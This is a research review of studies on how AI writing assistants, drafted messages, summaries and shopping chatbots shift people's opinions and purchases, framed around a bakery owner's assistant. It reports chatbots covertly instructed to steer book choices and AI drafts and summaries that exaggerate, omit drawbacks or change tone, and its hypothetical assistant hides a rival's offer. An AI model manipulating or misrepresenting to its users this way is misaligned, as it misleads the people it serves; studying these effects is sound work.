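People can also mistake someone else's answer for their own, but this doesn't reliably change how they intend to vote. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, gave people a political survey, secretly altered some of their answers to put them in the opposing camp, and asked them to explain the altered answers. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. Many defended positions they had never taken, and some changed how they intended to vote. But when Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues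 (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried a similar procedure in Argentina, voting intentions didn't change. Participants were less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, such as "I oppose this" and "I have just argued for it". According to the theory, people can relieve it by changing their attitude to match what they did. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this without AI, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Most laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising tuition fees, which students generally opposed. The experimenter reminded some students that they were free to refuse and simply told others to begin. A control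 group wrote about other university policies.

The usual version of the theory predicts more change among students who felt free to refuse, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Vaidis and colleagues found no such difference. On a nine-point scale, support for higher fees averaged 2.60 among students with a choice, 2.66 among those without one, and 2.14 in the control group. Among students who had also given their opinion at least a week earlier, support rose by about one point after arguing for higher fees and by about half a point after the neutral task. The effect of writing against one's own view was d = 0.26 or 0.31, depending on the measure.

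Sleegers argues, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, that this change supports the core of dissonance theory even though freedom of choice made no difference. Students who argued for higher fees did feel more uncomfortable and conflicted than the control group. But those who felt the most discomfort were the least favourable to higher fees, the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort drove the change. Strong opponents may have found the task unpleasant and kept their opinion.

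Dissonance explains the effect of writing assistants less well than it explains this experiment. The students had to argue against their own view, whereas people using an assistant can reject suggestions they disagree with. In the interviews, writers mostly kept suggestions that seemed true to them, so they had little inconsistency to resolve. One participant noticed moving away from an initially neutral position and was "fine with it".

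The replication is still useful for judging the AI experiments because it gives a rough measure of how much writing alone changes attitudes. Arguing one side for a few minutes moved attitudes by roughly as much as each slanted assistant did in 2023. An assistant may therefore shift opinions without being especially persuasive, just by leading people to write a more one-sided essay than they would have written alone.

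Writing one side of an argument also means thinking about only that side. A student who has spent five minutes looking for reasons to raise fees will have those reasons in mind when answering the survey question, and will have spent no time on the reasons against. Williams-Ceci calls this "biased scanning" and lists it as a possible mechanism, alongside dissonance and self-perception. *Reactive Writers* provides the most direct evidence for it. One participant described being convinced that social media had more disadvantages and starting to think "less about the pros".

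Of these explanations, selective attention fits the most findings. It can explain why people shifted even when they accepted none of the suggested words, since they still had to read and react to the suggestions. It can also explain why a list shown beforehand had less effect than suggestions that kept interrupting, and why the warnings failed. Someone who learns that an assistant is biased can discount its suggestions, but this doesn't bring to mind the arguments they would have thought of without the assistant.

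The evidence is not conclusive, and more than one process may be at work. An experiment could separate attention from self-perception by asking half the participants, after they finish the essay, to list reasons for the other side before they report their attitude. If the essay changed attitudes by directing attention, the list should undo much of the shift. If people infer their attitude from what they have written, more of the shift should remain, because the list doesn't change the essay. According to Science News, Naaman writes down some thoughts before turning to AI, to be sure of where the idea started. This practice would help if attention is the main cause.

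### Which explanations apply to someone who writes nothing

New information and selective attention can affect a person who only reads. The bakery owner reads a message of about 30 words on the packaging contract, slightly longer than a typical suggestion in the 2026 experiments. The message gives the owner a reason to renew and keeps attention on the current supplier. Both processes could affect the owner's decision, though probably less than they affect an essay writer, who sees one suggestion after another for several minutes.

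None of the writing experiments tested this directly, because all the participants wrote something. An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer to testing approval alone. Participants looked at 12 faces and judged whether they were more happy or more sad overall. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it on about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. So people will often adopt a biased system's answer without writing anything.

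That task was a difficult perceptual judgement, and the participants knew the AI had been trained to do it, so deferring to the AI could seem sensible. They had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The bakery owner hasn't, so she or he may be easier to influence.

Self-perception requires an action that the person regards as their own, but the action need not be writing. *Optimizing the ingredients for imagery-based interpretation bias modification for depressed mood* describes an experiment in which people rated holiday destinations before and after making a blind choice between them. The choice couldn't reflect their preferences, yet it changed their later ratings. This happened only when people believed they had made the choice themselves, and not when a computer had made it. Similarly, tapping "renew" might lead the owner to think better of the supplier. That can't explain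 the first approval, since the change comes afterwards, but it could make the owner more willing to approve the next request about the same supplier.

Dissonance seems least likely to matter, because it would require the owner to approve something against their own judgement, and an owner who objects can refuse.

In self-persuasion, people are convinced by reasons they think of themselves, and they don't need to type them. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of posters against drinking, explains that researchers sometimes phrase a message as a question because they assume readers will come up with their own arguments. An approval request such as "Shall I renew?" is also a question, and it might prompt the owner to think of reasons for renewing. But a busy owner may not think of any, and a request that already gives reasons leaves fewer for the owner to supply.

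*Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* found that self-persuasion worked better after people had felt a high sense of control, while direct persuasion by an authority worked better after they had felt a low one. The writers in the interviews felt firmly in control, the condition that favours self-persuasion. An owner hurrying through a backlog of requests may feel much less in control and might be more inclined to accept what the assistant says.

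An assistant may be able to influence what someone approves without changing that person's attitude. In *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues (2020) report a field experiment in which they gave some people arguments for following a rule and asked others to think of their own. Both groups followed the rule more often than a control group did, but only the people who produced their own arguments came to see the rule as more important. If the reasons in an assistant's approval request work like the arguments people were given, they could lead a business owner to renew a supplier's contract without changing the owner's opinion of the supplier. A survey of the owner's attitudes would then find no influence, even though the assistant's wording had changed the decision.

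## Do people accept AI drafts that misstate their views?

People often let an AI draft overstate their views, even when researchers ask them to correct it and nobody has told the model to exaggerate. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which little depended on the text. Doctors, who are responsible for the messages they send, edit AI drafts far more.

### Why approving a draft resembles approving an action

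Suppose the bakery's assistant drafts a reply to the packaging supplier: "We have been delighted with your service and look forward to continuing together." It then asks the owner, "Shall I send this?" The owner is content rather than delighted, and had hoped to bargain over the 4% price rise. After reading this email, the supplier will see little need to offer a discount.

The assistant asks the owner to approve sending a text. The owner makes one decision about a finished message, as when deciding whether to renew the contract, whereas someone using autocomplete accepts the model's words a few at a time.

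A draft should in one respect be easier to check than a request to renew, because the owner knows better than anyone whether "delighted" is true but can't say from memory how many deliveries came late. If people miss mistakes about their own opinions, they will probably miss mistakes about delivery records too. However, an exaggerated tone is easier to overlook than a wrong price, and a yes-or-no request gives the owner no text to correct.

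### How writers handled drafts of their own opinions

In the main experiment of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom each gave their views on three political propositions from a pool of 100. One of three commercial models (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) drafted a paragraph from the participant's rating, bullet points or own paragraph, and the researchers asked the participant to correct it.

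Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. The typical edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the original draft, where 1 means the two texts are identical.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. The analysis left out the 15.7% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, so it covers only drafts that people might have used. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, than their own paragraphs did. Confidence ratings had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the effect size for confidence was about 0.35, between small and medium.

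"Extreme" here means further from neutral on either side. On average, mild supporters and mild opponents of a policy both came across as firmer in their positions. Writers also seemed more optimistic (by 9.6 points) and less angry (by 3.7).

Confidence ratings rose by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs were rated near the bottom, compared with 2.6 points for those near the top. Some of this difference could be chance, because a writer whose first paragraph happens to get unusually low ratings will tend to get higher ones for any second paragraph. Still, a draft that makes everyone sound sure is least accurate for people who are unsure, such as an owner who hasn't decided whether to renew.

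Giving the model the writer's reasons as bullet points hardly helped. Across 20 impressions that readers rated on 100-point scales, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only a number and 10.2 when it had bullet points. The shift fell to 6.0 when the model was asked to "improve" the writer's full paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" it. Readers therefore still got a noticeably different impression of writers who had already put their views fully into words.

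### Slant that nobody asked for

AI drafts can exaggerate views on both sides of an issue without favouring either. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by researchers in Oxford and Potsdam, tested whether models shift texts toward one side. The researchers gave nine models human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to turn the arguments into posts or improve the existing posts while preserving the original voice and meaning. Classifiers, programs that sort texts by comparing them with labelled examples, then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

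When Google's Gemma 3 improved existing posts, it shifted them toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them against. The other models showed broadly similar patterns. The topics included Donald Trump as well as Hillary Clinton, feminism, abortion and climate change, so a left-wing slant can't be the whole explanation. The models may partly have been making posts sound more positive, as the drafts in the British experiment did. The same tendency could explain the exception for atheism if many posts against atheism express religious faith.

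A model's stated opinions correlated only moderately with its edits (0.41). The models gave favourable answers about atheism when asked directly, but their edits made other people's posts less favourable to it. Asking an assistant for its opinions would therefore miss some of the slant in what it writes for others.

A general instruction can also slant a model's output on a topic the instruction doesn't mention. The same researchers tested the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which the Grok model adds context to users' posts, with 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against. Grok supported the posts against abortion rights about 24 percentage points more often than the posts for them. The researchers then removed the feature's four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline that called for "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant.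 Similarly, a company that told its assistant to "keep things moving" might get more favourable descriptions of whatever lets a task finish.

The drift in each post is small, but it can build up when people respond to one another's edited posts. The researchers model this by having each person repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they see in others' posts. Let λ be the weight people keep on their original opinion, and let m be the weight the edited post gives to the writer's actual opinion, with the rest going to the AI's preferred position. If everyone is equally stubborn, influence is evenly balanced and AI edits every post, then

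final shift in average opinion = first shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so an initial shift of two points would grow to almost four. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users relying on the AI, the multiplier reached 8.9. These figures depend on users publishing whatever the model returns. The study had no human users, so it provides no evidence on how often people would do that.

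Language models can change what a text argues even when asked to fix only its grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after expert feedback. The researchers gave three models the same first drafts and feedback, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

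The researchers compared the results using embeddings, which represent texts as points in space so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only grammar. Embeddings also reflect style, so distance alone doesn't prove that an argument changed.

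In one example, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". This reversed the comparison, so the student's reason now contradicted the conclusion. The expert feedback might have encouraged changes beyond grammar, since some of it concerned claims and evidence. But Abdulhai and colleagues report that giving the models this feedback made their revisions less uniform.

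In a separate experiment, the same team asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a model. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%.

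The rise is weaker evidence of the model's influence than random assignment would normally provide, because participants decided for themselves how much to use the model. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more likely both to let the model write for them and to end up with a neutral essay. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. People may accept a text even when they notice that it doesn't sound like them.

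A model that overstates a view it has been given, and avoids taking a side when it has been given none, would produce both the neutral essays and the more extreme paragraphs in the British experiment. The British models always received at least a rating, which showed the writer's side, whereas some of the American participants may have given the model little more than the question. Neither the neutral nor the extreme text would accurately represent someone with a mild opinion.

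### Were the drafts good enough?

Perhaps writers left the drafts alone because they had nothing important to correct. In the British experiment, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. They had already finished their own paragraph, so choosing the AI's saved no work. In about half of those cases, they said they preferred it because it reflected their opinion better. People don't always express themselves well, so a draft that differs from someone's own paragraph might be closer to what they meant.

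The researchers compared readers' impressions with what writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. Writers also disliked the idea of AI making their political stance seem more extreme, rating their comfort with it at 35 out of 100 on average, compared with 81 for AI making their writing clearer.

A follow-up experiment suggests that writers liked the drafts partly because of features that came with the exaggeration. For each writer, the researchers had a model produce several drafts and used software trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's stance. This reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI's text in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The more faithful drafts also seemed less clear, confident and knowledgeable. Instructing the model not to distort the writer's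 stance had no statistically significant effect.

Sounding more certain has advantages. In later experiments, readers entrusted slightly more money to the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs and found those paragraphs more persuasive, especially when the AI had most changed readers' impressions. A writer who wants to win an argument might reasonably accept some exaggeration, but the bakery owner loses bargaining power by sounding delighted.

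Writers may also accept these drafts because they don't know what to look for. The researchers tested this with a new group of 669 writers, showing some of them pop-up messages, including one that warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None of the messages reliably changed how often writers edited or preferred the AI's text, and the researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But the messages didn't point to specific sentences or show writers how they would come across to readers, so a writer could believe that AI exaggerates in general and still see nothing wrong with the paragraph on the screen.

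People seem to edit AI drafts lightly partly because the drafts are good. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people with research expertise to prepare abstracts for an imaginary conference, and used payments to encourage good work. When participants didn't know where an abstract came from, they edited AI-written ones less than human-written ones, often because the AI-written ones were easier to read. Reviewers were about equally likely to accept either kind. However, participants were judging whether an abstract was fit to publish, and a fluent draft can meet that standard more easily than it can match a particular person's views.

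### Does more editing follow when the text matters?

The British writers cared moderately about the issues, giving them a median importance rating of 65 out of 100. Readers' impressions still shifted when the researchers excluded issues that writers considered unimportant or knew little about. But someone can care about immigration without caring about a practice paragraph on it that only strangers in a study will read. The researchers acknowledge that people might edit more carefully when they have something to lose.

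Baumler, Bao and colleagues, in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied writing that people usually want to do in their own words, such as wedding vows and apologies. The 81 participants gave a model details to turn into a draft, then had to edit it for at least two minutes. Their edits made the drafts more like their own unassisted writing (an effect of 0.55, measured similarly to d). The edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to the participants' own, according to a computer measure, yet participants considered them just as representative of their style as their unassisted writing. The study measured style rather than opinion, and the vows were for invented weddings, but the result suggests that people can edit a draft and still overestimate how much they have made it their own.

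People can also overlook a much larger discrepancy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9% of these swaps, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. They probably had no strong feelings about the answers, and some later said they had noticed swaps but hadn't reported them. People could likewise leave a bad draft unchanged because they are inattentive or reluctant to object.

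*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers trials in which models drafted replies to patients' messages. In real clinics, doctors and other staff used few of the drafts, and nearly all the ones they used needed edits before sending. A sceptic can fairly cite this against the 23% in the British experiment. Clinicians have professional duties, know their patients and can often recognise a wrong medical statement, while the British writers faced no penalty for a slightly overconfident paragraph.

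Careful checking can remove most serious mistakes. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. An owner with money at stake might well change "delighted" to "satisfied" before sending the email, but nothing in the draft would remind them to mention the rival's cheaper boxes.

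## Do AI-written summaries change decisions?

AI-written summaries can change people's opinions and what people say they would buy. In two field trials, the summaries also affected real purchases. But the largest reported effect comes from summaries that researchers picked for having badly changed the tone of the original.

### The San Diego study of product reviews

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues at the University of California San Diego measured how often models change the tone of a text, and whether such changes affect shoppers. They had six models summarise 1,000 long Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted a change of framing when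 the two labels differed.

The labels differed in 26.4% of cases. UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives 26.5% and applies it to reviews, but that figure is an average over reviews and interviews. For reviews alone the average is 22.4%, and individual models ranged from 14.5% to 34.5%. Newer models weren't obviously better. Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the newest of the six, had higher rates than GPT-3.5 and both Llama models.

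A summary can be labelled differently from the original review without being misleading. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives the example of a customer who praises a tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage and battery, and ends by returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary includes the complaints and some of the praise, and the customer did return the tablet.

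The classifier also makes mistakes. In a test on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it independently mislabelled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would have different labels even if no summary had changed the tone (2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.15). The three best models had roughly this rate. The real figure for classifier error is probably smaller, because when the classifier mislabels a review, it will often mislabel the summary in the same way. Still, the true share of summaries that changed the tone could be well below 26%.

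For shoppers, the direction of the change matters more than its frequency. The university attributes the extra buying to positive framing, but in the four models the earlier version breaks down, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

Alessa and colleagues recruited 70 participants and chose summaries that had made extreme changes to the framing of the original reviews, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading the summary and 52.3% after reading the original review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The researchers told their peer reviewers that participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

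The rounded purchase rates, 84% after reading a summary and 52% otherwise, differ by 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. Both the university and the paper's abstract incorrectly describe people as "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary.

Neither figure is a good guide to everyday shopping. If 4% of summaries turn a review positive, and each of those raises purchases by 31 points, the average rise across all summaries is only about 1.2 points. Summaries that tone down praise could cancel out that rise. The purchases were also hypothetical.

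The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because a summary is shorter and often easier to read than the review. Comparing the misleading summaries with accurate ones would have isolated it. One peer reviewer also objected that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that it doesn't establish whether models distort more than people do.

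Asking a model to be neutral hardly helped. When the researchers told one of the Llama models to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment, the share of its product review summaries that changed the review's framing rose from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share that leaned too heavily on the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 22.9%.

### What a reader can detect

A summary can influence people by leaving things out, by changing the tone of what it keeps, or by being read instead of the original. The bakery assistant's message does all three. It omits the rival's offer, turns "three of 50 deliveries came late" into "reliable", and saves the owner from opening the records. The San Diego test also combined them, since participants who judged a product from its summary did not see the full review.

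Omissions are the hardest problems to detect from the summary alone, as they are in a draft. A reader who sees no drawbacks listed may become suspicious, but still can't tell which ones the original contained.

A reader can notice some of a summary's tone, such as the "only" in "only 4% higher", and disregard it. But the reader can't tell from an enthusiastic summary alone whether the original was equally enthusiastic.

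People do know whether they have read the original. If they haven't, however, they have no means of checking for the other two problems.

### Leaving things out

The clearest evidence on omission comes from an experiment with search pages. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 adults in the United States a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Some participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results, and the researchers had told the model to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

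Summaries of the benefits made attitudes more favourable to the product or practice (d = 0.25), and summaries of the harms made them less favourable (d = 0.27). Everything in the summaries was already in the results, so new information can't explain the shift. The omitted points were on the same page, and participants spent about as long on that page as the control group did.

These effects are about as large as those of the slanted writing assistants in 2023, though the sizes aren't strictly comparable because the topics and questions differed. Like the bakery owner, the participants only read, so the result shows that reading a one-sided text can be enough to shift attitudes.

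The effects on intended behaviour and policy views were less consistent. Summaries of harms changed what people said they intended to do (d = 0.21) and their views on restricting the product or practice (d = 0.23), while summaries of benefits had no detectable effect on either. Benefit summaries had more influence on the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic. This supports the sceptics' point that the owner's knowledge of the business should help, although knowledge made no detectable difference to how harm summaries affected attitudes.

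Participants couldn't click the search results, so Xu and colleagues could not observe whether they would have checked the sources. The summaries were also more one-sided than a search engine would normally produce, so the study is a better test of how omission can influence people than of how ordinary summaries do.

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a trial of whether omitting weaknesses from review summaries affected users of a car-sales website in Asia, where the cars cost about $62,000 on average. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven groups. One group saw no review summary. The other six saw either a balanced summary, with strengths and weaknesses, or one that listed only strengths. Each type of summary was unlabeled, credited to a human editor or credited to AI, depending on the group.

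| Summary on the car's page | Dealer appointments requested per 100 cars viewed | Purchases | Purchases per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 60 | 28 |
| Balanced, no label | 2.5 | 70 | 32 |
| Balanced, human label | 2.4 | 97 | 44 |
| Balanced, AI label | 3.0 | 38 | 17 |
| Strengths only, no label | 2.7 | 85 | 39 |
| Strengths only, human label | 2.7 | 110 | 50 |
| Strengths only, AI label | 2.5 | 87 | 40 |

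Adding an unlabelled balanced summary to the page made no clear difference to appointments or purchases. Few users buy a car on any given site, so even with more than 20,000 people in each group, a gap of fewer than about 25 purchases is weak evidence of an effect.

Removing the weaknesses from an unlabelled summary raised appointment requests from 2.5 to 2.7 per 100 cars viewed, a statistically significant difference. Purchases per user rose by about a fifth, but plausible effects range from a fall of 12% to a rise of about two-thirds. The trial therefore can't show whether the omission leads people to buy, and it can't rule out a relative increase as large as the 60% in San Diego.

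The evidence is much stronger among users who were told that AI had written the summary. The bakery owner also knows that the message comes from an AI. More than twice as many of these users bought a car when the summary left out the weaknesses (87 against 38), a gap far too large to be explained by chance alone. But this result depends heavily on the group that saw the balanced summary with an AI label, which bought fewer cars than the group with no summary. A second trial would need to confirm that unusual drop.

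Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers believe AI has processed many reviews, which makes the strengths and weaknesses in its summary more credible. The strengths would persuade people to talk to a dealer, and the weaknesses would put them off when they are about to spend $62,000. This fits the results for balanced summaries, where the AI label raised appointments and lowered purchases. However, the trial didn't measure what users believed, so the explanation remains a guess.

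### Changing the tone

TripAdvisor's AI summaries of hotels appear to be more positive than the reviews they summarize. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared the summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. They scored each text with VADER, a program that adds up the positive and negative words and converts the total to a scale from −1 to 1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings and for those with few reviews, where a traveller most needs an accurate summary.

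The measurement probably exaggerates the drift. VADER gives almost any long, mostly positive text a score close to 1. Suppose eight of a hotel's ten reviews score 0.95 and the other two score −0.25. Their average is 0.71, the same as in the study. A fair summary would describe mostly good experiences and mention the complaints, and it might well score 0.94.

This could also help explain the larger gap for poor hotels, because their reviews are more mixed. It explains less well why the gap was larger for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen suggest that models default to the positive language they learned in training when they have little to summarise. A better test would be to have people guess a hotel's star rating from its summary, and compare their guesses with those of people who had read a human-written summary.

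The models in the San Diego study toned down praise more often than they added it, so AI summaries aren't always more positive than their sources. Those models summarised one customer's review at a time, whereas a hotel summary combines many guests' reviews. TripAdvisor may also give its model instructions that affect the tone.

A 1982 experiment suggests that professional knowledge may not protect readers much from the effects of wording, a question that neither study of tone settles. According to UX Tigers, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the statistics gave the share of patients who survived, 18% of respondents preferred radiation, compared with 44% when the same statistics gave the share who died.

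Anyone could have converted one version into the other by subtracting from 100, so readers may fail to correct for wording even when they have all the information they need. The choices were hypothetical, and a doctor treating a real patient might think longer. But correcting for the wording of an AI summary is usually harder than subtraction, because the doctor has to go back to the patient's record to detect a change of tone.

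### Replacing the original

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. AI summaries led users to spend less effort on detailed reviews and to look at more hotels. Purchases also rose.

Travellers may have booked because they had found a hotel that suited them, so the increase in purchases doesn't show that the summaries misled anyone. Comparing ten hotels by their summaries may be wiser than reading fifty reviews of two. The bakery owner would likewise benefit from short, accurate summaries of several suppliers.

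Reading the original text can correct the impression left by a misleading summary. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 people who imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and rubbish bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after seeing its description, then again after an AI summary and after four customer reviews, in either order. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing the judgements in a real Amazon summary, changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use", for example, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

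Summaries affected ratings more when people saw them before the reviews. According to the researchers' statistical model, a negative summary lowered ratings by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale when seen first, but by only 0.6 points when seen after the reviews. Positive summaries had much smaller effects, about 0.3 and 0.2 points respectively. That may be partly because the product descriptions had already made a good impression, leaving less room for improvement.

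The reviews influenced people about equally whether they came first or second. When the two sources disagreed, participants left 46% of their product ratings unchanged after reading the summary, compared with 23% after reading the reviews. So people who went on to read the reviews often revised their first impression. But the experiment showed everyone the reviews, and the Trip.com trial suggests that many shoppers with a summary wouldn't look at them.

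Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summary had changed their ratings more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may underestimate how much they rely on summaries. If so, they have little reason to check them.

Over time, AI summaries may also change the texts they summarise. *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examines how hotel reviews changed after a platform introduced AI summaries. Strongly negative reviews became less common, especially for lower-status hotels, and inexperienced reviewers began to imitate the summaries. Some of the drop in complaints may have come from guests choosing better hotels. But if some dissatisfied guests stopped writing reviews, even a traveller who reads every review will get too favourable a picture.

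## Do recommendations change choices that have real consequences?

A chatbot's recommendations can strongly change people's real choices, at least when someone has told the chatbot which option to promote. In one experiment, such a chatbot more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. In another, about two-thirds of investors picked the worse of two funds when a chatbot promoted it. Chatbots that had nothing to promote had much smaller effects or no detectable effect. These choices had real consequences, unlike the purchases in the San Diego study of review summaries, but the sums at stake were small.

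### Choosing a book to keep

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. In it, 528 people in the United Kingdom talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, then said which one they would buy. The assistant had hidden instructions to favour one novel for some participants and the other for the rest.

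Reversing the assistant's instructions changed which book about 36% of participants chose, though nobody actually bought one. This figure compares two assistants steering in opposite directions, so each would have roughly half that effect compared with a neutral assistant, if both steered equally strongly. About 39% of participants didn't notice the steering, but it also worked on those who did.

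In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

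Participants used a search engine or a chatbot, then said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who noticed no bias scored zero. The table shows the average score.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
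| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot raised the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share by another 34.4 points. The instruction to persuade therefore mattered much more than the conversational format. Each participant used one of five models from different companies, and the results did not differ reliably between models.

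The persuasive chatbots praised the sponsored books, linked them to the reader's tastes and described them at greater length. They also gave the other books flat descriptions or added warnings about them. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot disparaged the alternatives more, and this predicted their choice better than praise did. This is only a correlation, because the model adapted its tactics to each person. The bakery assistant's message similarly describes the alternative to renewal only as letting the contract "lapse".

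Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, as did 14.6% of those who used the covert one. When people suspected the openly persuasive chatbot, 80% of the books they thought it favoured were sponsored. A much larger share noticed the steering in the experiment by Werner and colleagues, perhaps because the instructions had told them that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books.

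The "Sponsored" labels helped little, even with an advance warning that the chatbot would promote some books. The share of participants choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Plausible effects range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so the labels might have removed a third of the effect of the instruction to persuade, but probably not most of it. This comparison is also weaker than the others because the researchers tested the labels a few weeks later, in a separate experiment.

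Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw which books had sponsors but did not realise that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. Some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The low detection score in this group is harder to interpret, because participants might not describe openly labelled promotion as bias.

The researchers then offered people $1 for the book to find out how much they valued their choice. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with a recommendation should have been more willing to take the money.

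The low rates also suggest that many participants were easy to steer because their preferences were weak. Most gave up a book worth about $7 for a single dollar, so many probably didn't care much which book they had. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

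The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books, so they paid participants the retail price instead. Since nobody knew this while choosing, it could not have affected the results.

### A choice with a right answer

Nobody can show that a reader who chose a sponsored novel made a mistake, since they may enjoy it as much as, or more than, the one they would otherwise have picked. A task with a right answer makes it easier to tell whether a chatbot is helping people or steering them. If it only helps people understand their options, more of them should choose correctly whichever option it promotes.

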